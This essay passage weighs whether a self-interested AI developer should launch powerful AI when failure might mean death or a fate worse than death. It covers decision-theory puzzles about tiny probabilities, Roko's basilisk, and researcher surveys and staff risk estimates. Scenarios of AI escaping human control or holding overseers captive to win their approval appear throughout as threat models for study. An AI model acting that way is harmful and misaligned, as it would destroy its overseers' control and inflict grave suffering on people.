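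Even on the rising side of the curve, a developer may have reason to continue. Suppose that further alignment work would cut p from 40% to 10% but raise s from zero to 0.1%. The developer would gain 420 QALYs from the lower risk of death and lose about 3 from the higher s at L = 1,400, or 141 at L = 140,000. They should want the work to continue in both cases. It would do them more harm than good only if L were above roughly 420,000. Tomasik suggests that people who worry about near misses can probably achieve more by studying how to prevent them than by trying to increase or reduce alignment research in general.

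### Whether safety measures make failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures of many kinds could do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse. They apply the same reasoning to AI in four steps:

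1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful the AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until the AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

They acknowledge in a footnote that the comparison has a limit. Once a fall would kill the climber, climbing higher can't make the fall any worse. If extinction were the worst that an AI could do, the argument would likewise no longer hold once an AI was able to kill everyone. But they think an AI might do worse than kill everyone, in which case a later failure could still be worse than an earlier one. In a developer's personal gamble, this is the difference between treating death as the worst outcome and including L.

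Optimists reply that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because safety measures depend on fallible people, such as safety programmers and regulators. Near-perfect safety also requires great precision, while a powerful system can do damage by acting at random. Even if AI increased safety and danger equally, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happened, the more damage it would do.

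Another reply is that people can reduce the harm from a failure, as a net would if the climber fell. The philosophers answer that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it, but they make an exception for measures that make failure both less likely and less harmful. Handles fixed to the rock would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did, so they might be a good idea even though they let her climb higher.

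A third group of critics objects to judging a measure only by the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and someone can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but it also saves lives. Cappelen and colleagues accept this for the example, but reply that AI disasters are less certain and less independent of one another, and that an industry that looks safer might attract money that brings the final disaster closer.

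The argument depends most on its first step. If failure is certain and grows worse with power, the obvious response is to stop increasing that power, and they list a ban on some AI research among the possible policies. The third step's mechanism can work even if failure isn't certain. Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology's most powerful version safer can lead rivals to deploy it when they would otherwise have used a weaker version, and that this can increase the total risk. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the risk.

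For a developer who thinks success is possible, the value of a safety measure depends on how bad the remaining failures would be. Suppose a measure cuts the chance of failure from 50% to 10%, but the remaining failures involve a more powerful AI and are sometimes worse than death. The developer's expected value from success rises from 700 to 1,260 QALYs, so the measure is worth having unless the remaining failures average more than 5,600 QALYs below death. At L = 140,000, the average would reach that level if 4% of the remaining failures left the developer a target. At L = 14 million, 1 in 2,500 would be enough. A measure that also kept fates worse than death out of the AI's goal would help the developer in the way the handles help the climber.

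## Whether a very small or unknown probability may be ignored

The largest s a developer can accept shrinks as L grows. At p = 10%, the limit was 1 in 11,500 when L was 14 million, but the formula allows L to be larger. At the same p, a developer who puts s at one in a billion should still refuse to launch if L is above about 1.2 trillion QALYs, such as 12 billion years at a weight of −100. If L has no upper limit, any s above zero can rule out a launch.

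Most people would doubt the expected-value calculation sooner than give up a 1,400-year life to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. But anyone who wants to ignore a small risk needs a rule for how small it must be, and the rules philosophers have proposed lead to very different conclusions for the developer.

### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue by Bostrom (2009), is the best-known example of the problem. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times the money the next day. Pascal refuses. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money, Pascal trusts him even less, because he doubts that the man has that much.

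The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal values every happy day equally and puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him. For an offer of 1,000 quadrillion days, the expected gain is

1,000 quadrillion / 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal can't find a mistake in this, and hands over his wallet.

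Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, originally described it as a threat. In the version that *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* discusses, the mugger threatens to create simulated people and make them suffer unless he gets the wallet. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* constructs the puzzle without magic, using realistic but minute chances that everyday actions affect humanity's long-term future.

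Fanaticism is the philosophical term for the view that Pascal acts on. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it as the view that, for any probability above zero and any finite value, there is some larger finite value such that having that probability of getting the larger value is better than getting the smaller one for sure. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also covers bad outcomes: for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. A developer who puts no upper limit on L and maximises expected value has to accept this.

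### Ignoring chances below a threshold

In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed that people can treat an event as certain not to happen if its probability is about 1 in 10,000 or less. *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010) explains that he chose this level because a man of 56 has no fear of dying on any given day, and Buffon's mortality tables put the chance of such a death at about that level.

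Buffon's threshold falls inside Kokotajlo's range for a reversed goal, which runs from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300,000. With his central figure of 1 in 30,000 as s, expected value ruled out launching once L passed about 36.6 million. Buffon's rule treats this s as zero, so launching could not be ruled out however large L was. The rule also removes most of the case for waiting. In the earlier example, a year of work that cut this s by a tenth was worth 47 QALYs to the developer, but a developer following Buffon's rule gains nothing from that reduction.

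A different threshold reverses the answer. The philosopher Bradley Monton also argues, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), that people should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake, but his threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* explains that he worked backwards from what he would pay to play a coin game whose prize doubles with every flip until the first head. The game's expected payoff is infinite, but he would pay only $50, which amounts to ignoring runs of more than about 50 flips. Kokotajlo's whole range is far above this threshold.

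Buffon's method doesn't clearly support 1 in 10,000 for a developer today. A healthy person with a 0.15% chance of dying in the coming year has a daily chance of about 1 in 243,000. If that is the level of risk a developer can live with fearlessly, 1 in 30,000 is eight times too high. Lack of fear is also weak evidence that a risk should be ignored, since someone who gives no thought to dying today may still look both ways before crossing the road. That Buffon's man ignored a chance of death is also little evidence that he would ignore a chance of something worse.

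A daily chance of 1 in 10,000 also adds up to about 1 in 28 over a year, which few people would ignore. So whether the rule allows someone to ignore a risk depends on how they divide it up. This is one of the objections in Barrington (2022), *Deontological decision theory*. Suppose a developer thinks that an AI could make them a target in five separate ways, each with a chance of 1 in 30,000. Each chance is below Buffon's threshold, but together they come to about 1 in 6,000, which is above it.

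The same problem arises when a risk is divided among many people. Rethink Priorities describes an asteroid that will end all life unless someone diverts it. A billion people could each take a moderately burdensome step that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If everybody ignores chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody acts. Similarly, a thousand researchers at a laboratory could each remove a one-in-a-million chance of the targeted outcome. Each contribution is far below Buffon's threshold, but together they remove a chance of 1 in 1,000.

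Barrington also points out that a person who ignores everything below a threshold becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. A developer who follows Buffon would see no reason to choose a design with an s of 1 in 10 million over an otherwise identical design with an s of 1 in 20,000.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, construct a better version of the rule. It sets aside the most extreme results at each end, as long as their total probability is below the threshold, and uses them only to break ties. It counts the five ways of becoming a target together, because all of them are worse than death and so belong to the same extreme end. The developer would also pick the safer of the two designs, but would not give up even an hour to make it safer still, because the extreme results matter only when the options are otherwise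 equal.

Monton argues that people may ignore tiny chances because they live only once. Someone who keeps paying muggers will almost certainly end up poor and won't live long enough for a rare win to make up the losses. This is a good reason for Pascal to refuse the mugger. It applies less well to a developer who turns down a launch, because they give up a great prize but aren't left destitute and can still expect about 40 more years of ordinary life.

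### Limiting how much a bad outcome can count

Another way to stop L from dominating is to cap how bad any outcome can be. With a cap of 1,400 QALYs, the limit on s is 44% however long a bad state lasts. With a cap of 140,000 QALYs, the limit is 0.9%. The result then depends on the cap instead of L, so the developer needs a reason for choosing one cap over another.

Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of such a limit for bad outcomes. They think it is at least arguable that extra happy years eventually add little, but further bad years do not seem to become any less bad. A limit also leads to strange choices. If a million bad years already count for 99.9% of the worst possible score, the developer should prefer a 49.9% chance of a billion such years, or any larger number, to a 50% chance of a million.

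Bostrom's exponential curve and Growiec and Prettner's utility function don't help here, because they limit gains but not losses.

### Counting risk separately

The philosopher Lara Buchak separates how good each outcome is from how much a person minds taking risks. Beckstead and Thomas regard her theory as the best-defended alternative to expected utility. One can work out an ordinary expected value by starting from the worst outcome and adding each improvement multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. For the developer this gives

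−L + (1 − s) × L + (1 − p − s) × V1,

which is the same sum as before in a different order. Buchak's theory first adjusts the chances with a risk function. Squaring them is a simple way to represent caution, because it turns a 90% chance into 81% but leaves certainty unchanged:

−L + (1 − s)² × L + (1 − p − s)² × V1.

When s is small, this roughly doubles the weight of the targeted outcome. It also lowers the value of the prize. At p = 10% and L = 14 million, the limit on s tightens from 1 in 11,500 to about 1 in 25,600. A cautious developer therefore has more reason than a neutral one to take a small s seriously. Taking square roots instead would represent a taste for risk and roughly halve the weight of the worst outcome. Neither function prevents fanaticism, because a large enough L still determines the result when multiplied by any fixed weight above zero.

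The rules give completely different answers in some cases. The table assumes p = 10%, s = 1 in 30,000 and L = 140 million, which is ten times the largest illustrative loss. Never launching is worth 40 QALYs under every rule.

| Rule | Value of launching | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected value | −3,407 | Never launch |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 1,260 | Launch |
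| Ignore chances below 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | −3,407 | Never launch |
| No loss counts for more than 1,400 | 1,260 | Launch |
| Squared chances (a cautious form of Buchak's theory) | −8,199 | Never launch |

### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is true, at least about what is morally better. He imagines someone with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. He accepts that funding the research is better even if the chance is 1 in 10^100, although he finds this counterintuitive.

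He doesn't trust that intuition, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. He cites studies in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million, and another in which many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. If people can overlook a 1% chance of lasting harm, a developer's feeling that a 1 in 30,000 chance is too small to matter is poor evidence that it can be ignored.

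Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse conclusions. One is that the ranking of two options can depend on remote events that neither option affects, such as events in ancient Egypt. This can happen if utility is limited, because the value an action can add then depends on how much value there already is, wherever and whenever it came about. A cap on how bad a developer's whole life can be would have a similar effect, because somebody who had already suffered for a very long time would have almost no reason to prefer release to another million years of suffering.

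But accepting fanaticism has a drawback too, as Beckstead and Thomas show with a deathbed bargain. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years at a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each swap looks good. After 50,000 swaps, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

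A theory that approves every swap, and the trade of the first ticket for the last, is what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, meaning fanatical. A theory that rejects some swap is timid, because it lets a tiny fall in probability outweigh any increase in the reward, however large. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

They note that the argument also works for suffering. The sequence starts with one bad year for certain, and each step multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1%. Every step looks like a change for the worse. Yet most people would happily exchange the certain bad year for the final prospect, since the suffering in it will almost certainly never happen. So no consistent way of treating L will satisfy all of a developer's intuitions, and a strange result alone does not refute the method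 that produced it.

### Chances that nobody can estimate

These puzzles treat the probability as known, which s is not. When developers call an outcome speculative, they may mean that it is very unlikely, or that nobody has the evidence to say how likely it is. Rethink Priorities draws this distinction with roulette. At an honest casino with 38 slots, a player knows that the chance of any one number is 1 in 38. At an unfamiliar casino, the player might think it equally likely that the wheel is fair and that it is rigged to land on black every time. Their chance of red is then

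0.5 × 0.474 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.237,

and this number mostly describes what the player doesn't know about the casino.

Engineers can measure how often radiation corrupts a memory cell, so a developer who calls that event speculative can only mean that it is rare. An AI might also learn to want its overseers' approval and keep them alive in a terrible state to get it. A developer who calls this speculative means that there is no evidence to show how likely it is, so the chance may be large or small.

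Rethink Priorities argues that a lack of evidence can sometimes justify rounding a small probability down to zero. A ruler marked only in centimetres can't show whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 cm wide. Similarly, if a person can't tell from their evidence whether a chance is one in a billion or zero, they may treat it as zero. Monton calls such probabilities amorphous and says that life-changing decisions should not depend on tiny adjustments to them.

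This helps a developer only if s is negligible across the whole range that the evidence allows. The earlier calculation of one part of s gave 1 in 12,500 or 1 in 125 million, depending on an invented figure. At L = 14 million, the expected loss is 1,120 QALYs in the first case and 0.1 in the second. If the developer gives the first case a 10% chance and the second 90%, the average loss is still about 112 QALYs. Almost all of that loss comes from the first case, so a developer can treat s as zero only if they can nearly rule out the possibility that it is fairly high.

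Rethink Priorities finds rounding down hardest to defend when there is one possible catastrophe and a precaution against it has only a small downside. In the asteroid case, suppose the chance that a particular missile works is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. Guessing too high would waste the money spent on the missile, while guessing too low could mean losing everything, so Rethink Priorities favours using a higher figure. A developer deciding whether to spend a year on reducing s faces the same kind of imbalance, since the delay would lose a healthy person less than one QALY. Rounding down is more reasonable when every option carries remote dangers, for instance if a terrorist might steal the missile and use it to steer the asteroid towards the Earth.

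### Threats that point in opposite directions

Some remote dangers would give a developer a reason to build AI. In 2010, a user called Roko posted an argument of this kind, later known as Roko's basilisk, on the forum LessWrong. Roko imagined a future AI whose goal is to have come into existence as early as possible. The AI could punish people who knew it might exist but did not help build it, or punish simulated copies of them. Roko argued that if people today can foresee this punishment, fear of it gives them a reason to help.

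Few people who have examined the argument accept it. By the time the AI exists, everyone has already helped or not, so punishing those who didn't would use resources and gain the AI nothing. Carrying out the threat would make sense only if the AI followed an unusual decision theory, under which it keeps to a policy if it would have benefited from people predicting that policy. Even then, people today can't check what it will do. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* observes that the threat version of the mugging disappears for anyone who commits in advance to ignoring all blackmail. An AI has little to gain from threatening people known to do this.

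That policy protects a developer from threats but not from near misses. An AI whose goal has the wrong sign makes no demands, so refusing to give in can't deter it.

The basilisk also has opposites, such as a spiteful AI that might punish the people who did build it. Hiller and Hasan (2023) use this kind of symmetry against the mugger in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. In their story, the mugger gets Pascal to think only about what might happen if he pays, until a stranger points out that another magical being might reward him for keeping his wallet. Pascal has no more reason to believe in one reward than in the other, so he can ignore both.

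Two chances may differ even if a developer has no reason to think that either is larger. Suppose the chance that an AI punishes people who stayed away is 1 in a million, and the chance that one punishes its builders is 1.1 in a million. At L = 14 million, the difference is worth 1.4 QALYs. At L = 14 billion, it is worth 1,400, as much as the entire prize. A developer who is equally unsure in both directions can treat the expected difference as zero. But if L has no upper limit, the slightest evidence that one chance is larger would be enough to decide the choice, and the developer can't know beforehand which option it would favor.

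Hiller and Hasan do not extend their argument to risks with ordinary causes. In their example, Pascal steps back from the mugger because distance makes the man less likely to knock him out, and nothing offsets that benefit. Several ways of becoming an AI's target resemble this case more than the basilisk. Training on overseers' ratings may give an AI a reason to care about those overseers, and it has no matching reason to care about someone who never worked on it. The best reason for a developer to continue is also an ordinary risk, that a cruel rival might win if they stop. Unlike with the basilisk, developers can examine the evidence for that risk.

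### Treating speculative benefits the same way

The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Hey and colleagues quote, thought it reasonable to treat an extremely improbable event as impossible. But he saw no good theoretical reason to draw the line at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10 billion. This makes it easy for someone to hear an estimate of 1 in 30,000 and then choose to ignore anything below 1 in 10,000. It therefore matters whether a developer stated their threshold before hearing the estimate, and whether they apply it to the total risk from the whole project or only to one small part at a time.

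Developers who ignore the targeted outcome because there is no evidence from which to estimate its probability should apply the same rule to benefits. That would exclude most of a 1,400-year life, which depends on an AI that doesn't exist yet producing medicine that doesn't exist yet. If they ignore only the bad outcome, they can accept up to a 97% risk of death. If they also ignore those extra years, and expect a successful launch to give them 60 years, the limit falls to one in three.

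A developer who applies the same threshold to benefits and harms may still end up counting the benefit and ignoring the harm. They might have grounds for thinking that a successful launch has an even chance of greatly extending their life, and that s is below one in a million. Under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, they could consistently count the long life and ignore the targeted outcome. But they would need evidence for both figures, and would have to count the targeted outcome if a better estimate put s above the threshold.

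## What laboratory staff say about the worst outcomes

It is hard to find out how developers treat the targeted outcome in practice, because no published survey appears to have asked employees of frontier laboratories about fates worse than death. The available evidence consists of surveys of AI researchers in general, open letters, company policies and public remarks by staff. Most of it concerns how likely people think extinction is, and much of it would look the same whether or not developers also feared something worse.

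### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run four large surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the third, which 2,778 researchers answered in the autumn of 2023. All had published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals in the previous year. About 15% of those invited took part.

In one question, participants had to assume that machines would some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then assign probabilities totaling 100% to possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst option was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for this outcome was 5%, and 38% of participants gave it at least 10%.

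Extinction is only an example in that wording, so a researcher who feared something worse could have included it. But readers couldn't tell from the answer, because a researcher who put 5% on extinction and one who put 5% on endless captivity would both have written 5%.

Each participant also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Participants asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this gave a median answer of 5%. Those asked how likely it was to result from people failing to control an AI gave a median of 10%, although the first question also covered such cases.

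Because these answers resemble those for the "extremely bad" category, Grace and colleagues suggest that most participants had extinction or disempowerment in mind for that category too. They discuss the possibility that people were thinking of something less severe, but not that some were thinking of something more severe. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, about the previous survey, AI Impacts also guessed that much of the worst category meant disasters on the level of extinction.

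Adding disempowerment makes the answers even harder to use in a developer's personal calculation. People who have permanently lost control of their future could be comfortable or miserable, so the same category covers outcomes far above death and far below it. Suppose that two developers both answer 10%. One means only death, so a launch is worth 1,260 QALYs to them under the earlier assumptions. The other means a 9.9% chance of death and a 0.1% chance of the targeted outcome. At L = 14 million, a launch is worth

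0.9 × 1,400 − 0.001 × 14,000,000 = −12,740 QALYs.

The first developer should prefer launching to never launching, and the second should not, yet their survey answers are identical.

A much smaller s would also go unnoticed, in this case because of rounding. Kokotajlo's estimate of 1 in 30,000 is about 0.003 percentage points, and a developer who added that to a 10% risk of extinction would still write 10%. The results could therefore look the same even if every participant had counted the targeted outcome.

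AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. Invitations went to 19,874 email addresses, about 10% of which produced a response, and the analysis covers 1,580 people. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%. Across all three versions of the question combined, 51% of participants gave at least 10% and 26% at least 25%. Participants still disagreed widely. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the 25th percentile was only 1%.

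People who repeat these results often leave out disempowerment. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view as something like a 10% chance that "this technology kills us all". The question had allowed for survivors, but his summary leaves them out and gives no information about what their lives would be like.

Neither survey is a good guide to what laboratory staff think. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals the sample is drawn from.

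Some critics object to asking about extinction at all. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that many of its questions adopt the viewpoint of people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and argues that this promotes the idea of an existential threat. A survey about fates worse than death would presumably put off even more people like him, and those who still took part might be unusually worried.

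The way researchers ask about small risks can also greatly change the answers. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the format of the question. Estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of other low-probability events. An error of that size, such as the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion, would make any survey estimate of s almost useless for the developer's choice.

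### Other ways of asking

Several recent surveys define disaster by deaths or financial losses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. Its examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population, according to a *Bloomberg* report on Insider.gr.

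These definitions are sensible for planning against mass death, but they could completely miss a fate worse than death, since an AI might keep a hundred developers in a terrible state and leave everyone else alone without killing anyone.

Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries. The poll's definition of catastrophe included a "permanent and serious loss of human control over the future" alongside extinction. This definition has the same problem as AI Impacts' question. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, while others thought it low or impossible to estimate.

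In another poll, Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 9.7% expected AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll did not specify the kind of harm, so these researchers could have meant anything from extinction to lasting oppression.

The AI Impacts surveys include one danger that people would have to live through, which is authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. In 2023, 73% of the participants who rated a list of scenarios thought this one deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was about 70% in the fourth survey, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Researchers may therefore worry more about people misusing AI to oppress others than about an AI choosing to do so. But Grace and colleagues point out that someone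 might call a scenario concerning because it is likely, disastrous, or both. Most authoritarian governments also don't make all their subjects' lives worse than death.

For RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, 3,718 researchers described in their own words what worried them most about AI. An open question like this gives people the best chance to raise outcomes the survey's designers have not thought of, so anyone who feared being kept alive in a terrible state could have said so. About 3% mentioned existential risk, with similar proportions in universities and industry, and a larger group mentioned controlling or aligning future AI.

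However, the question was about people's greatest worry. A researcher who put the probability of the targeted outcome at 1 in 30,000 could take it seriously and still write about misinformation, which is already happening. RAI UK's figures also cover only the most common concerns, so a few unusual answers might not appear separately.

In the earlier *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, researchers estimated the probabilities of several ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%. The researchers' median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6. They evidently thought the usual scenarios left out a lot, but the "other" category doesn't show whether they had fates worse than death in mind.

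Some staff at OpenAI and DeepMind were asked in a small 2021 survey how likely it was that the future would be worth drastically less than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. That could include extinction, an s-risk, or a pleasant future that wasted most of its potential. It would probably not include the targeted suffering of one developer, because a single person's suffering would barely change the value of the whole future.

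### Open letters

In 2023 the heads of several AI companies and hundreds of other people signed a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes it in full. Extinction is the only harm from AI that the statement mentions.

The signatories of the one-sentence statement on extinction risk included people with direct control over frontier systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) lists Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. It also lists OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and board member Adam D'Angelo. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* adds Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Their signatures show that they were willing to publicly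 treat extinction as a serious risk, but not what else they feared.

In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The dangers it listed included greater inequality, misinformation, and a loss of control that could end in extinction, which was again the worst outcome listed.

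Two years later, a much larger group of employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also signed, says the signatories want the US government to help them pace AI progress. Akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the signatory list, in *Pacing the Frontier*, contains 1,134 signatures as of 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Clark gives a later total of around 1,337.

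The signatories range from Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to recruiters, salespeople and software engineers. One might support slower development because they worry about extinction, another because they worry about a permanent dictatorship, and a third because they worry about losing their job. A letter that required them to agree on the worst possible outcome would probably attract fewer signatures, so I put little weight on the fact that these letters don't mention fates worse than death.

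### Company policies

Safety frameworks set out which dangerous abilities companies test for and what precautions those abilities require. These frameworks matter more than open letters for the developer's gamble, because staff are supposed to follow them when deciding whether to release a system.

OpenAI's 2025 framework defined severe harm in terms of deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. Anthropic's original 2023 policy used deaths and financial damage as its examples of a catastrophe. Google DeepMind, which updated its framework twice in 2025 according to the Future of Life Institute, has focused on abilities that could help people cause severe harm or let an AI escape human control. OpenAI's definition comes closest to including fates worse than death, because a grave injury can leave someone alive in a terrible condition. But none of these documents had a separate category for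 such fates.

A company can reduce s without mentioning it. Good security, for example, makes it harder for a cruel ruler to steal an obedient AI, and keeping control of an AI prevents it from holding anyone captive. Other measures in these frameworks would do little to reduce s. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon would not reveal that it had learned to value its overseers' approval, or that a small fault could reverse its goal.

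Some leaders rarely discuss extinction, let alone anything worse. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's leadership seldom addressed extreme risks. It quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as suggesting in 2025 that the biggest risk could be "missing out". Pichai was also talking about a gamble, but the loss he described was a missed benefit.

### What individual developers say

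Staff have been more specific when speaking for themselves, particularly since September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes his accusation that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". According to NDTV, he claimed that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post introduced millions of people to researchers' estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe.

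According to Fortune (2026), he thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt locked in a race and believed that no competitor would act as responsibly as they would. This is one former colleague's impression of thousands of people, but it fits the earlier argument that someone can consider a project extremely dangerous and still want their own company to finish first.

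Several other current and former staff have given estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from Evan Hubinger, Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports Neel Nanda's, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports Amodei's.

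| Person | Employer | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within the next decade |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction, no date given |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, no date given |
| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70% (reported) | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
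| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" |

Amodei's wording is the broadest and could include outcomes in which people survive but wish they had not. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people might also survive. But both phrases could equally describe extinction.

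All of the estimates are below the 97% limit in Bostrom's two-outcome model. A selfish developer who accepted the highest estimate and regarded death as the worst result would still expect to do better by launching than by never launching. At a 70% risk of death, launching is worth 420 QALYs, compared with 40 for never launching.

But if p is high, a much smaller chance of a fate worse than death is enough to make never launching the better choice. With p at 70% and L at 14 million, the limit on s falls to about 1 in 37,000. Kokotajlo's 1 in 30,000 exceeds that limit, though it would not if p were 10%. Staff who publicly state a high p therefore have more reason to think about s, because the launch has less expected benefit to outweigh it.

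These estimates don't come from a random sample. Nanda's is from a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. According to SMARTmania, Palisade had filmed 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and published 12 interviews. It found people through its own contacts, and those who agreed usually had something they wanted to say. Palisade acknowledges that the group is unrepresentative and contains too many safety researchers. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her.

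Two interviewees gave reasons for staying or leaving that concerned the effect of their work on everyone. Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risks, and Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Neither is reported to have considered whether leaving might protect him from an AI that singled out its builders.

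### How developers describe their own gamble

A few developers have said more directly what risks they would personally accept. In 2023, while working with OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the "Faust parameter", the highest risk of an existential catastrophe that a person would accept in return for humanity learning the answers to its greatest questions.

This is an unusually honest description of why AI appeals to a curious person, and it resembles the limit on p in Bostrom's model. But the number covers only one kind of catastrophe. Someone who would accept a 2% risk of a quick death might refuse a 0.01% risk of living for centuries in a state they hated, so each outcome needs its own limit. The prize also differs from Bostrom's, because a person who mainly wants answers gets most of the benefit soon after a successful launch and may care less about living for another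 1,400 years.

In 2025 Musk said he would like to be alive to see what happened with AI, even if the result was not good. If someone fears only missing the event, survival is a benefit whatever the AI does, but in the targeted outcome survival is what makes the person worse off. Musk may well have been thinking of a dramatic but tolerable future, so I would not treat his remark as a considered view about fates worse than death. It does show how easily someone can talk about a bad outcome for humanity without imagining that it could harm them in any way besides killing them.

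In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly told his team that they would build a bunker before releasing AI with general human-level ability. He expected governments to want the technology so badly that the researchers would need physical protection. Intelligibberish's *90 OpenAI Employees Told Her the Truth. Here's What They Said* (2026) takes this account from the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*.

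Sutskever thus considered that building AI might put its builders in particular danger. He described a threat from people who wanted the technology, not from the AI, and he did not say in that remark what he thought they might do. Still, the remark is some evidence that leading developers imagine being targeted personally, and not only being harmed along with everyone else.

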